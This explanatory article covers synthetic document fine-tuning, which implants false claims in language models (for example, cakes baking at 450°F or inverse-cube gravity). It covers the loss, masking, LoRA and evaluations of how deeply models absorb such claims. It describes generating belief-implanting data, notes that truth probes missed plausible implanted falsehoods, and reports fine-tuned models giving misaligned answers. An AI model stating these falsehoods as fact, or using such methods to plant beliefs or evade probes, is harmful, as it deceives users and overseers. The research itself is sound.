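# Fine-tuning on false documents and instruction tuning: what a language model absorbs and when it uses its context

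## How models are trained on documents and on instructions

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Its abilities come from training, in which an automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers inside the program until its predictions fit a body of text. Developers usually train a model first on an enormous collection of documents, which gives it most of its knowledge, and then on examples of requests with good responses, which teach it to answer questions. They can also train the finished model on new documents later.

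Training a model on documents can affect it quite differently from training it on instructions. A model trained on documents that state a falsehood often comes to answer as if the falsehood were true. Training on instructions can teach a model to take its answers from text that a user supplies, even when that text contradicts the answer it would otherwise give. But instruction-tuned models still learn falsehoods from documents, and instruction tuning sometimes makes a model worse at using supplied text.

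### Tokens, loss and weights

A model processes text as tokens, short chunks that are often a word or part of a word. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a family of Meta models that researchers later used in experiments with false documents. These models have a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and one token covers an average of 3.94 characters in a sample of English text.

During training the model goes through a text position by position, and at each position it gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary. The training program then looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that really does come next. The next-token loss is the penalty for having made that probability low. For the token $x_i$ at position $i$ the penalty is

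$$\ell_i(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(x_i \mid \text{all earlier tokens})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and $p_\theta$ for the probabilities that the model computes with them. The loss on a text of $S$ tokens is the mean penalty over every token after the first:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{\ell_2(\theta) + \ell_3(\theta) + \dots + \ell_S(\theta)}{S-1}$$

*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) gives an equivalent formula, with a further average over all the training texts.

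Suppose a text reads "preheat the oven for the cake to 450°F", and "450" is a single token. If the model gives "450" a probability of 0.01, the loss at that position is −log 0.01, or about 4.6. If the text said "350" instead and the model gave that a probability of 0.9, the loss would be about 0.1.

After each batch of text the program computes the gradient, which records for every weight how much the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. It then moves all the weights a small step the other way:

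$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step, though practical optimisers also rescale the step for each weight. In the cake example, the step raises the probability of "450" at that position. Because probabilities add up to one, it also lowers the probability of other tokens, probably including "350".

The training step changes the model's weights slightly, but it doesn't store the sentence as a separate record. The new weights make "450" a bit more likely in this place and, to some extent, in similar places. How similar they must be has to be tested. The effect might be limited to texts with nearly the same wording, or it might extend to a question about ovens in a commercial bakery.

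### From documents to instructions

Pretraining applies this loss to whole documents, on nearly every token. Meta's developers pretrained the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion weights, on 15.6 trillion tokens. They packed several documents into one training sequence but prevented the model from using one document as context for another. One document can therefore affect predictions on another only by changing the weights.

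A model's answer can draw on two sources. Parametric knowledge is stored in the weights, so the model can state it without being given it in the text. Contextual knowledge comes from the text before the current position, such as earlier sentences of the same document or a passage that a user has pasted in. *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes a model as balancing the two when it writes a response. Context reliance is how far the answer follows the supplied text when the two conflict.

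Training on documents teaches a model to use its context as well as to store knowledge in its weights. Suppose an article gives the figure of 450°F in its second sentence and repeats it in its tenth. If nothing earlier in the article indicates the number, the model can predict the first mention only from its weights. It can predict the second mention by copying the first. Next-token prediction therefore rewards using the context long before instruction tuning begins.

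Document fine-tuning continues pretraining on an existing model. To implant a false claim, researchers use a version called synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF). They have one model write thousands of texts that all treat the claim as true, then train another model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) generated 40,000 such texts per claim, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The texts averaged about 500 tokens, for a total of about 20 million, a little over a millionth of the Llama 3 pretraining data. The team mixed in 40,000 ordinary web documents and trained with a "pre-training-style loss" on everything except a short tag at the start of each synthetic document. The tag and the web documents were meant to stop the model from bringing up the claim in answer to unrelated questions.

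Most of these experiments used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which had been instruction-tuned before it was trained on any false documents. The results therefore show that instruction tuning does not always protect a model from documents it is trained on later.

Instruction tuning uses pairs of request and response. A chat template joins each pair into one sequence, with special markers to show where the user's words end and the assistant's begin. The loss is the same as before, except that each token gets a switch $m$, set to 1 for tokens of the response and 0 for everything else:

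$$L_{\text{IT}}(\theta) = \frac{\sum_i m_i\,\ell_i(\theta)}{\sum_i m_i}$$

This is called loss masking. With $m = 1$ everywhere, the formula is the ordinary next-token loss. Masking requires only a tiny change to the training code. The program runs the whole sequence through the model as usual and sets the loss on the input to zero, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains.

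The model still reads a masked request, and its predictions for the response depend on it. When training improves those predictions, the gradient also runs back through the processing of the request, so the weights that do this processing change. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* states explicitly that the mask only selects terms of the loss. With the request masked, the model is not trained directly to predict the request itself. If a user's message says that cakes bake at 450°F, masked training does not push the model towards writing that message.

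The convention has been stable for some years. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) used the same one-or-zero switch, and in *Motif 3* (2026) a prediction counts toward the loss only when its target token belongs to an assistant response. Some details vary. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two models trained from the same checkpoint. One was trained with loss on every assistant turn of a conversation, and the other, meant to reason before answering, with loss on the final turn only.

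Developers don't have to mask the request. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, applied the loss to the request too, leaving out only the template's markers, and often got better models, especially when the requests were long and the responses short. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) gives the request's tokens one weight in the loss and the response's tokens another. Conventional instruction tuning sets the request's weight to 0 and the response's to 1. Setting both to 1 makes every token count equally, as in document training, so the losses of the two procedures differ only in the weight on the request.

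Instruction tuning is rarely the last step in training a released model. The Llama 3 developers alternated it over several rounds with a method that trains on human preferences between answers, and the Mellum2 developers followed it with reinforcement learning, which trains the model on scores given to its own outputs. A difference between an "Instruct" model and its pretrained parent may therefore come from instruction tuning, but the comparison alone can't establish that.

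### Low-rank adapters

Updating every weight of a large model is expensive, so many experiments use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The method freezes the original weights and trains a small correction beside them. For a layer with weight matrix $W_0$, the output for an input $x$ becomes

$$y = W_0 x + BAx$$

where $A$ has only $r$ rows and $B$ only $r$ columns, with $r$ far below the dimensions of $W_0$. Usually $B$ starts at zero, so that at the outset the model behaves exactly as it did before, and after training the product $BA$ can be added into $W_0$ for good, as *BaLoRA* (2026) sets out. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports up to 10,000 times fewer trainable weights on GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion.

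Slocum and colleagues trained adapters of rank 64. For a square matrix 8,192 wide, the internal width of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 model, such an adapter has about one million trainable numbers instead of 67 million. They found that even adapters of rank 1 implanted claims strongly, though these needed ten passes over the documents. This is evidence against the idea that such small adapters can only add a superficial habit.

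LoRA restricts how the weights can change. It does not affect which tokens are included in the loss, so developers can use it for document training or instruction tuning.

### One false claim in three forms

Cakes usually bake at 350°F, and a model that has only been pretrained will generally say so. Slocum and colleagues used the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, bundled with other bad advice (frozen butter, a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract). They classed it as "egregious", their category for falsehoods that contradict basic knowledge.

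The claim can appear in a training document, in a prompt, or in a training pair of request and response. The table shows in bold the tokens that count toward the loss.

| Form | What the model reads | Where the loss falls | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document | **Professional bakers set the oven to 450°F for cakes.** | Every token after the first | Yes |
| Prompt | Professional bakers set the oven to 450°F for cakes. At what temperature should I bake a cake? | Nowhere | No |
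| Request and response | At what temperature should I bake a cake? **Bake it at 450°F.** | The response only | Yes |

In the document, "450" is one of several hundred tokens. The rest of the loss comes from words like "professional" and "oven", and everything else that makes the text read like a piece about baking. The training program does not identify which token states the claim.

The prompt does not train the model. The model computes probabilities with fixed weights, so they retain nothing from the conversation after it ends. An answer of "450°F" may be largely due to the pasted sentence, while "350°F" would mean that the model had relied on its parametric knowledge instead.

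The pair in the table is unusual because the request gives no hint of 450. To predict the response well, the model must get the number from its weights, as it must at the first mention in a document. Training on this pair therefore teaches the model a claim about cakes, whether true or false. Slocum and colleagues trained on synthetic chats of this sort, including one in which a user asks for sources on professional cake baking and the assistant calls 450°F the definitive temperature. If the baking document is added to the request, with the response and the mask unchanged, the model can lower its loss by copying the number from the request. Training on this version may teach the model something closer to how to use the text in a request.

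### What counts as believing it

A model that outputs "450°F" may be doing any of several things, and the experiments make little sense until they are apart.

The model may be reciting, which means continuing a training document with the words that followed in the original. It may be recalling the claim, answering 450°F to a question whose wording it never met in training. It may be using the claim to reason about something else. Slocum and colleagues tested for this by asking models to write code for a smart oven, or to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, since hotter ovens would wear out sooner. Or the model may be following a claim in a document in its prompt, in which case its answer should return to 350°F when the document is removed.

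A single direct question cannot distinguish a model that has memorised one sentence from a model that would use the figure to design a whole kitchen, because both answer "450°F". Reasoning with the claim does not show that it is stored in the weights, since a model can also reason from a document in its prompt. Telling these cases apart requires questions that go well beyond the original wording, asked both with the document in the prompt and without it.

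"Belief" is shorthand for the pattern that such questions bring out, and implies nothing about experience. An implanted belief is a claim that a model acquires through training and then uses across questions and tasks. Slocum and colleagues measure belief depth by how widely a model applies the claim, how well the claim survives challenge, and whether the model's internal activity resembles its activity on true statements. The last measure is a useful cross-check because it does not rely on behaviour.

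The pattern need not be consistent. One of their models, trained on documents in which gravity follows an inverse cube law, used that law to solve physics problems but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. There may be no further fact about whether the model believed the law. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, suggests that models have no crisp beliefs to check, only "a collection of belief-like behavioral tendencies". Talking about tendencies seems safer, and it replaces a vague question about belief with several that researchers can test one at a time.

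### Loss, masking or data

A model can absorb a false document, yet learn from instructions to use the text in front of it. The usual comparison of SDF with instruction tuning cannot separate the effects of the loss, the masking and the data, because nearly everything differs between the two. SDF computes the loss on almost every token of 40,000 texts that support a single claim. Instruction tuning computes it only on responses, in a chat format, over thousands of unrelated requests.

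Both procedures penalize each counted token by −log p, so the penalty alone cannot explain any difference in their results. Testing the effect of masking requires training on the same texts twice and counting different tokens each time. When Slocum and colleagues did this with their synthetic chats, masking the user's turns weakened the implanted claim. To isolate the effect of the data, researchers have to keep the mask fixed and vary what the examples demand. Wang and colleagues point out that many instruction examples have answers the model already learned in pretraining, so it can respond correctly while paying little attention to the supplied text. These examples have the same mask as those whose answers appear only in the supplied text.

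## Does the training loss distinguish a true statement from a false one?

The next-token loss measures how well a model predicts a text, not whether the text's claims, such as the temperature for baking a cake, are true. Training can therefore favour a true statement over a false one only where its truth affects the text, for example because most writers state it or because other sentences depend on it.

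One way to check this argument is to suppose that in another world cakes really do bake best at 450°F, but its writers happen to have produced exactly the same documents as ours. A developer there who trains a model from the same starting weights, on the same documents in the same order, gets the same loss on every token, the same gradients and the same final weights, even though the model is right about cakes in one world and wrong in the other.

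### Eight documents against two

Suppose ten documents contain the same sentence about baking, with the same words before the number. Eight of them give 450 and two give 350. Let $p$ be the probability that a model assigns to "450", and let all the rest go to "350". The mean loss at that position is

$$L(p) = -0.8\log p - 0.2\log(1-p)$$

Here are the losses for a few predictions, in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms:

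| Probability of 450 | Probability of 350 | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.86 |

A model reaches the lowest possible loss by matching the proportions in the documents. A model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to the correct temperature has almost four times that loss.

The gradient leads to the same result. If $p$ is the probability the model assigns to "450", each document that gives 450 raises the model's score for "450" in proportion to $1-p$, and each document that gives 350 lowers it in proportion to $p$. At $p = 0.5$, the upward total from the eight false documents is 4 and the downward total from the two true ones is 1, so the score rises. At $p = 0.8$, both totals are 1.6 and the score stops changing. Whether a document is true does not affect the size of its contribution.

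The result holds for any number of possible tokens. If $q(x)$ is the share of documents that continue with token $x$ after some earlier text, the mean loss splits into two parts:

$$-\sum_x q(x)\log p(x) = -\sum_x q(x)\log q(x) + \sum_x q(x)\log\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

The first sum on the right depends only on the documents, so changing the model does not affect it. The second sum is never negative and is zero only when $p$ equals $q$.

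Statisticians call this task density estimation. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses it to explain why a pretrained model's confidence tends to be about right. If scaling a whole group of the model's probabilities up or down would reduce the loss, training has not reached a minimum, and further training should correct those probabilities. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was correct. Reducing the loss also makes a model reproduce errors that are common in its training text.

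Even error-free training text would not prevent a model from making errors, according to the same paper. Birthdays follow no pattern, so if a person's birthday appears in the training data once or never, the model can do little better than spread its probability over many dates. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

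The cake calculation rests on the strong assumption that the words before the number are identical, which gives the model no clue about which kind of document it is reading. Real documents differ in their sources, style and other statements. The calculation also describes the best possible predictions, and a network of limited size with limited training may make different ones. Either difference could give true statements an advantage.

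### Why models often give true answers anyway

Models trained with this loss get many facts right, despite the false text on the internet. Much of this accuracy comes from how often the correct claim appears in the training text. For example, most cake recipes give an oven temperature close to 350°F.

Errors also tend to differ from one another. Suppose only four documents in ten give 350 and the other six each give a different wrong temperature. The best prediction is now 0.4 for "350" and 0.1 for each of the others. A program that always outputs the most probable token will answer "350" every time, although 60% of the documents are wrong. When thousands of synthetic documents repeat a false claim in the same form, its probability isn't split among different answers.

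Training may favour correct answers even when they are no more frequent than wrong ones. Correct answers in arithmetic follow from rules that a model can learn, while mistakes often follow no consistent rule. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this by training models from scratch on mathematics problems with both correct and incorrect solutions.

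### Right and wrong answers in equal numbers

The main corpus had 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice, once with a correct step-by-step solution and once with one that contained an error. In one version, the errors were random, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11. In another, a single false rule produced all the errors for a type of problem, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c instead of ab + ac.

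Researchers usually test a model's preference by comparing the correct answer with one wrong answer. Krestnikov shows that this test is biased when errors scatter. If a problem has 12 possible errors, a model that only reproduces frequencies gives 0.5 to the correct answer and about 0.04 to each error. The correct answer wins every comparison, even though the model gives correct and incorrect answers the same total probability. Krestnikov therefore added up the probability of every error that the generator could have produced:

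$$s = \frac{P(c)}{P(c) + P(w_1) + \dots + P(w_n)}$$

Here $c$ is the correct answer, $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the possible errors, and $s$ is the correct answer's share of their combined probability.

A model that only matches frequencies scores exactly 50% on this measure, however many errors are possible. The table shows the share next to pair accuracy, a version of the usual test. Pair accuracy is how often the correct solution has a lower mean loss per token than the error in the corpus.

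| Weights in the model | Random errors: pair accuracy | Random errors: share | One false rule: share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

In the model with 86 million weights, the correct answer had a real advantage over random errors, but its share was 9 points above chance, compared with 37 points for pair accuracy. The share was nearly identical, at 59.4%, on a second corpus in which each problem appeared with either a right or a wrong solution.

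Small models assign some probability to answers that never occurred in training, so their very low shares do not show a preference for errors. In a related calibration test on a corpus with no errors, the smallest model assigned the correct answer a probability of only 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the largest.

When the false solutions all followed one consistent rule, the correct answer had no advantage at any model size. Its share was slightly below 50%, mainly because the false solutions were about half a token shorter on average, and shorter strings tend to get more probability. Among solutions of equal length, its share was 49.3% for the largest model.

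### Errors that a model can predict

A false rule differs from random errors in several ways, so Krestnikov ran another experiment that changed only how the corpus's wrong answers were chosen. Each problem had about 17 possible wrong answers, and all of them always counted toward the share. In the random condition, the generator picked one at random. In the learnable condition, it took the last digit of one number in the problem, looked it up in a fixed table of ten offsets, and added the offset to the correct product. A model can learn this lookup and then predict the wrong answer from the problem.

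Krestnikov trained models of five sizes, from 418 million to 3.08 billion weights. The share of the correct answer was 54.5% to 56.8% with random errors, 49.3% to 50.7% with one false rule, and 43.1% to 44.7% with the learnable lookup. Lookups that depended on two or three digits were harder to learn and gave 47.6% to 49.2% at the two sizes tested. The share stayed above 50% with another selection rule that was just as deterministic but that no model learned.

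The correct answer apparently has an advantage only when a model can't predict the error. This fits the argument based on the training loss, because predictability is a property of the text.

However, a share below 50% could also mean that the models became less confident in the correct answer and spread the remainder widely, without moving towards the false answers. When compared only with the wrong answer that the lookup selects, the correct answer's share was still 65.1% in the models with 474 million weights. The random and learnable corpora also contained different problems, and the three largest model sizes had only two training runs per condition.

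Frequency had a large effect throughout. When 60% of the solutions followed one false rule, the smallest models favoured the false solution in 72% of problems, and at 80% they favoured it in 90%. (These figures count problems, so they are not directly comparable to the probability of 0.8 in the cake example.) Random errors had a smaller effect. Krestnikov trained 86-million-weight models with one, two or four random errors for every correct solution. If only frequency mattered, the correct answer's share would be 50%, 33.3% and 20%, but the measured shares were 56.3%, 44.9% and 36.1%. The correct answer's share was therefore always higher than its frequency, but it was below half when most of the solutions were wrong.

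Models trained with random errors also solved more problems when they wrote out their own solutions. At the largest of the original sizes, they solved 52.8%, while models trained with one false rule solved 35.5%. Scattered errors may explain part of this gap too, because the correct answer can be the most probable one even if its probability hasn't increased.

### What Krestnikov withdrew

The paper's experiments no longer support the explanation behind its title, which is that training favours truth because truth compresses well. Minimising the next-token loss is equivalent to finding the shortest code for a text, and a compact rule needs a shorter code than thousands of unrelated mistakes. On this view, a false system should do worse the more information it takes to describe.

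Krestnikov built two experiments to show this. The first mixed several false rules and picked one at random for each problem. Going from one rule to two barely changed the correct answer's share (47.9% to 47.8%), although pair accuracy rose from 47% to 79%. The second used a single false rule with a table of 1 to 64 stored numbers. As the table grew, the correct answer's share in the largest model fell from 55.6% to 51.3% against all the errors the table could have produced, although it rose steadily from 55.6% to 71.8% against the one error in the corpus. In both experiments, the apparent gain came from errors being spread over more than one wrong answer.

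The paper now presents compression only as a motivation and an interpretation, no longer as a measured mechanism. It also withdraws the first version's claims that consistent errors score below chance and that the preference for correct answers appears at every size.

In one exception, the table held just one number, so the false rule added the same constant to the first multiplication in every problem. Because this rule is consistent, the correct answer should have had no advantage, but its share was 55.6% in the largest model and 62.6% in the smallest, and above 50% in every run. Perhaps the correct answer benefited because the rule left all later steps correct, but Krestnikov has no measured explanation. It is therefore too strong to conclude that training never filters out a consistent falsehood.

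The advantage of correct answers over random errors may depend partly on the architecture, since an older design of model, with 413 million weights, gave the correct answer only 51.2% of the time. Nearly all the clean evidence also comes from formal mathematics. But Krestnikov also trained models on Wikipedia paragraphs in which one fixed mapping replaced names throughout (every "France" became "Japan"), and the true version won 46% to 49% of comparisons, so the models again showed no preference for the truth. When the replacements were random, there were too many possible false paragraphs to add up, so those results are inconclusive. The largest model was less than a hundredth the size of the largest Llama 3 model, and Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial systems.

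### How truth can become useful for prediction

Some sceptics go further than the argument from the loss and claim that a language model's internal workings cannot be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023) quotes the computer scientist Murray Shanahan, who argued that a bare language model has no real knowledge because "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction".

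Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this argument confuses a system's goal with its means. Natural selection rewards reproduction, with no separate reward for accurate beliefs, yet humans form accurate beliefs about many things because these helped their ancestors survive. A model trained only to predict text might keep track of truth if doing so improved its predictions. Even if the loss has no term for the world, then, it doesn't follow that the model cannot represent truth at all.

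In the cake example, suppose that the eight false documents come from a careless website and the two true ones from a careful one, and that earlier sentences in each document reveal its source. A model that learns to use this clue can give nearly all its probability, in each document, to the number that appears in it, which lowers its loss from 0.50 to almost zero. A tag that marks reliable text could provide the same clue. The model still predicts "450" on the careless site, but something close to the distinction between true and false now helps it predict the text.

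*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a model can learn during pretraining to represent truthful sources as a cluster, which the paper calls a truthful persona. This is possible because truthful sources tend to resemble one another, for instance in formal style and in agreeing on certain facts. The model can then use the persona to predict what a truthful source would write on a new topic.

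One test of the idea used Alpaca, an instruction-tuned model, and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Fine-tuning on true answers raised the proportion of truthful answers to other, factually unrelated questions from 39% to 74%, while fine-tuning on false answers lowered it to 10%. Learning about blood types and personality can't teach a model about the climate, so the training must have changed something more general. Fine-tuning on ordinary question-answering data produced no such improvement. Some of the gain may come from shallow patterns, because the right answer to a TruthfulQA question is often "no".

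A simple classifier could also predict whether an answer would be truthful from the model's internal activity before it wrote the answer, but only moderately well. It scored about 65% on a measure that combines precision and recall.

Joshi and colleagues studied where a persona comes from by training small models on equations from invented sources. Each arithmetic operator had two possible meanings, and the researchers labelled one of them true at random. When some sources used the true meanings consistently, the model completed a truthful source's equations with the true meaning even for an operator that source had not used in training. This generalisation failed when each source was right about a different set of operators.

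The labels were random, so "true" in this experiment meant only "the meaning that one group of sources shares". Swapping the labels would not have changed the training text. The experiment supports the persona account and also shows how a model could form an equally useful persona around a group of sources that are consistently wrong.

The small models seemed to compute both answers before producing one. Classifiers recovered the true and the false answer from the same internal activity far better than they recovered an unrelated answer. If large models work similarly, fine-tuning may only have to change which answer the model gives. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) extends this idea to a general account of AI assistants, in which pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters and later training brings out and refines one of them.

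### Truth without a recognisable style

A model might be able to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones by style alone. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) removed that clue by using training sequences of just two statements, each pairing a subject with an attribute, such as a country with its capital. With probability $\rho$ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. The model could judge whether the second attribute was likely to be correct only by comparing the first statement with what it had learned from the rest of the data.

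A model that works out whether it is in a true or a false sequence can predict the second attribute better. With very many possible attributes, the saving in loss is

$$H(\rho) = -\rho\log\rho - (1-\rho)\log(1-\rho)$$

This is 0.50 nats for $\rho = 0.8$, the same as in the cake example, because a clue to the source removes the same uncertainty. For $\rho = 0.99$ it is only 0.06 nats.

Even that small reduction in loss was enough for a one-layer model to learn to distinguish true sequences from false ones. With 99% of sequences true, the model memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 training batches and at first predicted them even after a false statement. After around 7,500 batches, a linear boundary in its internal activity could separate true and false sequences. At about the same time, the model began to give the correct attribute less probability after a false statement. A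 model trained only on true sequences showed no such separation once fully trained.

Results from Llama 3 8B, a much larger model trained on ordinary text, were consistent with this. The correct completion of a factual statement was 4.55 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Shifting the model's internal activity in the direction that separates true from false statements partly reversed this effect.

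It is less certain that falsehoods cluster in ordinary text. In the annotated news articles that Ravfogel and colleagues used, two events from the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But such labels generally mark events that an article presents as not having happened. An article that correctly reports two cancelled meetings would count towards the clustering, so the result is weak evidence that false assertions occur together.

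In these experiments, Ravfogel and colleagues define a subject's true attribute as the one that appears frequently for that subject in the training data. By that definition, a model in the cake example whose documents give 450°F eight times in ten would treat 450°F as the truth and 350°F as the mistake.

Probes, which are classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, have a related problem. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* points out that a probe that separates true statements from false ones may instead be detecting whether a statement is commonly believed or asserted in textbooks, because these properties nearly coincide with truth in any set of statements that researchers can label with confidence. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) found that the direction separating true from false also varies with the layer of the model,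 the type of task and the instructions in the prompt. When Slocum and colleagues trained probes specifically to catch falsehoods implanted by SDF, the probes missed the most plausible ones. However a model represents truth, further training on false documents can apparently change which statements it represents as true.

### Fine-tuning a model that already knows better

At first, a pretrained model has a much higher loss at the temperature token when a document gives 450°F than when it gives 350°F. The difference comes from the weights learned in pretraining. A true report of a surprising recent event could produce just as high a loss, and the gradient would move the model towards it just as strongly. As Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) write in *Knowingly Wrong*, an update that contradicts a model's prior knowledge "looks the same as a false fact".

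After fine-tuning on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion weights, gave wrong answers to new questions in these areas. But when offered a choice between a right and a wrong answer, it still assigned more probability to the right one. The training had changed what the model wrote without fully replacing what it had learned earlier.

How much of the earlier knowledge survives depends on the data. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues made two sets of false question-and-answer pairs for 12 facts about recent events. To generate the first set, they instructed a model to assert the false version of each fact. For the second, they described a world in which the false version was true, along with its consequences. They removed these instructions before training. Both sets taught the model to state the falsehoods, but the second moved it further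 from its original knowledge than the first. After training on the second set, a truth probe usually rated the false version above the true one.

The models that kept more of their original knowledge while asserting the opposite also gave more harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to unrelated questions. The correlation was strong, but it doesn't establish that the inconsistency caused the misbehaviour. All of these experiments used LoRA on question-answer pairs. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues did not test SDF, whose documents surround a false claim with this kind of coherent story.

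## When a model uses a false claim and does not merely repeat it

A model that answers "450°F" may only be reciting its training documents. To rule that out, researchers ask about things the documents never mention, then try to argue the model out of its answers. Wang, Griffin and colleagues published a first set of such tests in April 2025, in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*. Slocum and colleagues published harder ones that October.

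### How the documents are made

SDF starts from a "universe context", a description several paragraphs long of a world where the false claim is true. In the description for the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, Isaac Newton discovers that law and publishes it in 1687. Under an inverse cube law, doubling the distance between two bodies cuts the force to an eighth instead of a quarter, but the claim alone leaves open whether a year on Earth still lasts as long. The description can settle such questions in advance, so that thousands of documents don't contradict each other.

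A language model condenses the description into a list of key facts. For each fact it then does the following:

1. It lists kinds of document that might mention the fact.
2. It turns each kind into ideas for specific documents.
3. It writes several documents for each idea.
4. It criticises each draft and rewrites it to fit the description better.

Wang and colleagues first reported that the rewriting step gave a large improvement, but they published a correction in June 2025. Because of a bug, the model that wrote the drafts did not receive the description, so some drafts were inconsistent with it, and rewriting fixed them. With the bug fixed, rewriting helps only modestly. Generating a full set of 40,000 documents with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, costs about $80.

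Slocum and colleagues train Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on the documents and the added web texts, normally in a single pass, and do not repeat its instruction tuning afterwards. The documents are not conversations, but nearly all the tests are, so whatever the model learns has to carry over from one format to the other.

Models also learn the false claims when the documents are put into a chat format. OpenAI's fine-tuning service computes the loss only on the assistant's replies, so Wang and colleagues built conversations in which the user writes "DOCTAG" and the assistant replies with a whole document. This implanted the claims more strongly, but it also did more damage to the models' general abilities. The procedure computes its loss as instruction tuning with a masked request does, but it trains on SDF data, and here the data seem to have determined what the model learned.

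### Four ways of asking

Wang and colleagues tested twelve false claims. Four concerned events after the model's knowledge cutoff (the date at which its training text ends), four concerned events before it, and four were egregious. They worked mainly with Claude 3.5 Haiku and repeated the tests on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and two other models. They asked about each claim in four ways:

- a question with four options, about some detail of the false world;
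- a question with two options, one true and one false;
- an open question, with a second model grading the answer;
- a comparison, in which the model reads descriptions of both the true and the false world and reasons about which is more likely to be real.

The trained models mostly answered as if the false claims were true on the first three. The comparison was harder, and scores on it fell steadily as the claims became less plausible. Larger or more capable models were no more resistant. Overall scores on egregious claims stayed roughly level from Claude 3 Haiku to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

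Some of these scores should be compared with a baseline. For the period after the cutoff, the researchers picked surprising news, such as President Trump's announcement of a $500 billion AI project called Stargate. The false version changed the amount to $5 billion, which a model with no information about either version may well rate as more likely. The scores on the open questions about events also cover only the answers the models gave. The original model declined to answer these questions about half the time, and the trained model about a fifth of the time.

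A simpler way to make a model state a falsehood is to put it in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. When Wang and colleagues pasted the false description there, it worked at least as well as SDF for the plausible claims and much worse for the egregious ones. If a model can pass a test with only a pasted description, passing that test is weak evidence of how training has changed the weights.

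### Twenty-four claims and three methods

Slocum and colleagues doubled the number of claims and added a class of technical falsehoods.

| Class | Claims | Example | Conflict with what the model already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science or history |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs its own cracks by absorbing methane | Sounds plausible until someone examines it |
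| Before the cutoff | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts news in the training text |
| After the cutoff | 5 | President Trump dropped his April 2025 tariff plan within days | None |

The researchers sorted the claims by judgement, but they also found a measurement that predicted how well SDF would implant each one. Before any training, they recorded the probability the model gave to the false option in two-option questions. This probability predicted implantation with an $r^2$ near 0.6 on most measures, so it accounts for about 60% of the variation between claims. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted much less. When a claim starts with a very low probability, training has to raise that probability more before the model will state the claim, and the claim may also contradict more of what the weights already encode.

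The researchers compared SDF with two other methods. The first was a system prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 designed to be as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the one that worked best. The second was AlphaEdit, which changes the weights directly. It treats a layer of the model as a lookup table, in which the subject "cake baking" leads to "350°F". AlphaEdit finds the layer that seems to hold this association and alters one weight matrix so that the same subject leads to "450°F". To protect other associations, it allows only changes that keep the layer's response to 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text the same.

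AlphaEdit did badly throughout, often implanting one detail of a story and none of the rest. The researchers had to break each description into single sentences and reduce each one to a subject and an object, a format that fits a fact about a capital city better than one about a ballot measure. A short edit such as "the amendment passed by 52% to 48%" doesn't identify the amendment, while a longer one mixes the extra words into the internal activity that AlphaEdit uses to look up the subject. Making more edits per fact didn't help. The comparison is somewhat unfair to direct editing because the claims came as rich stories, the kind SDF was built for, but a model would need such stories to reason with a claim at all.

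### Questions the documents never answered

In the first group of tests, Slocum and colleagues have the model complete a practical task, answer a question about a consequence of the claim, or estimate a quantity that would differ if the claim were true. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, judges whether each response is consistent with the false claim or with the facts, and the researchers discard ambiguous responses.

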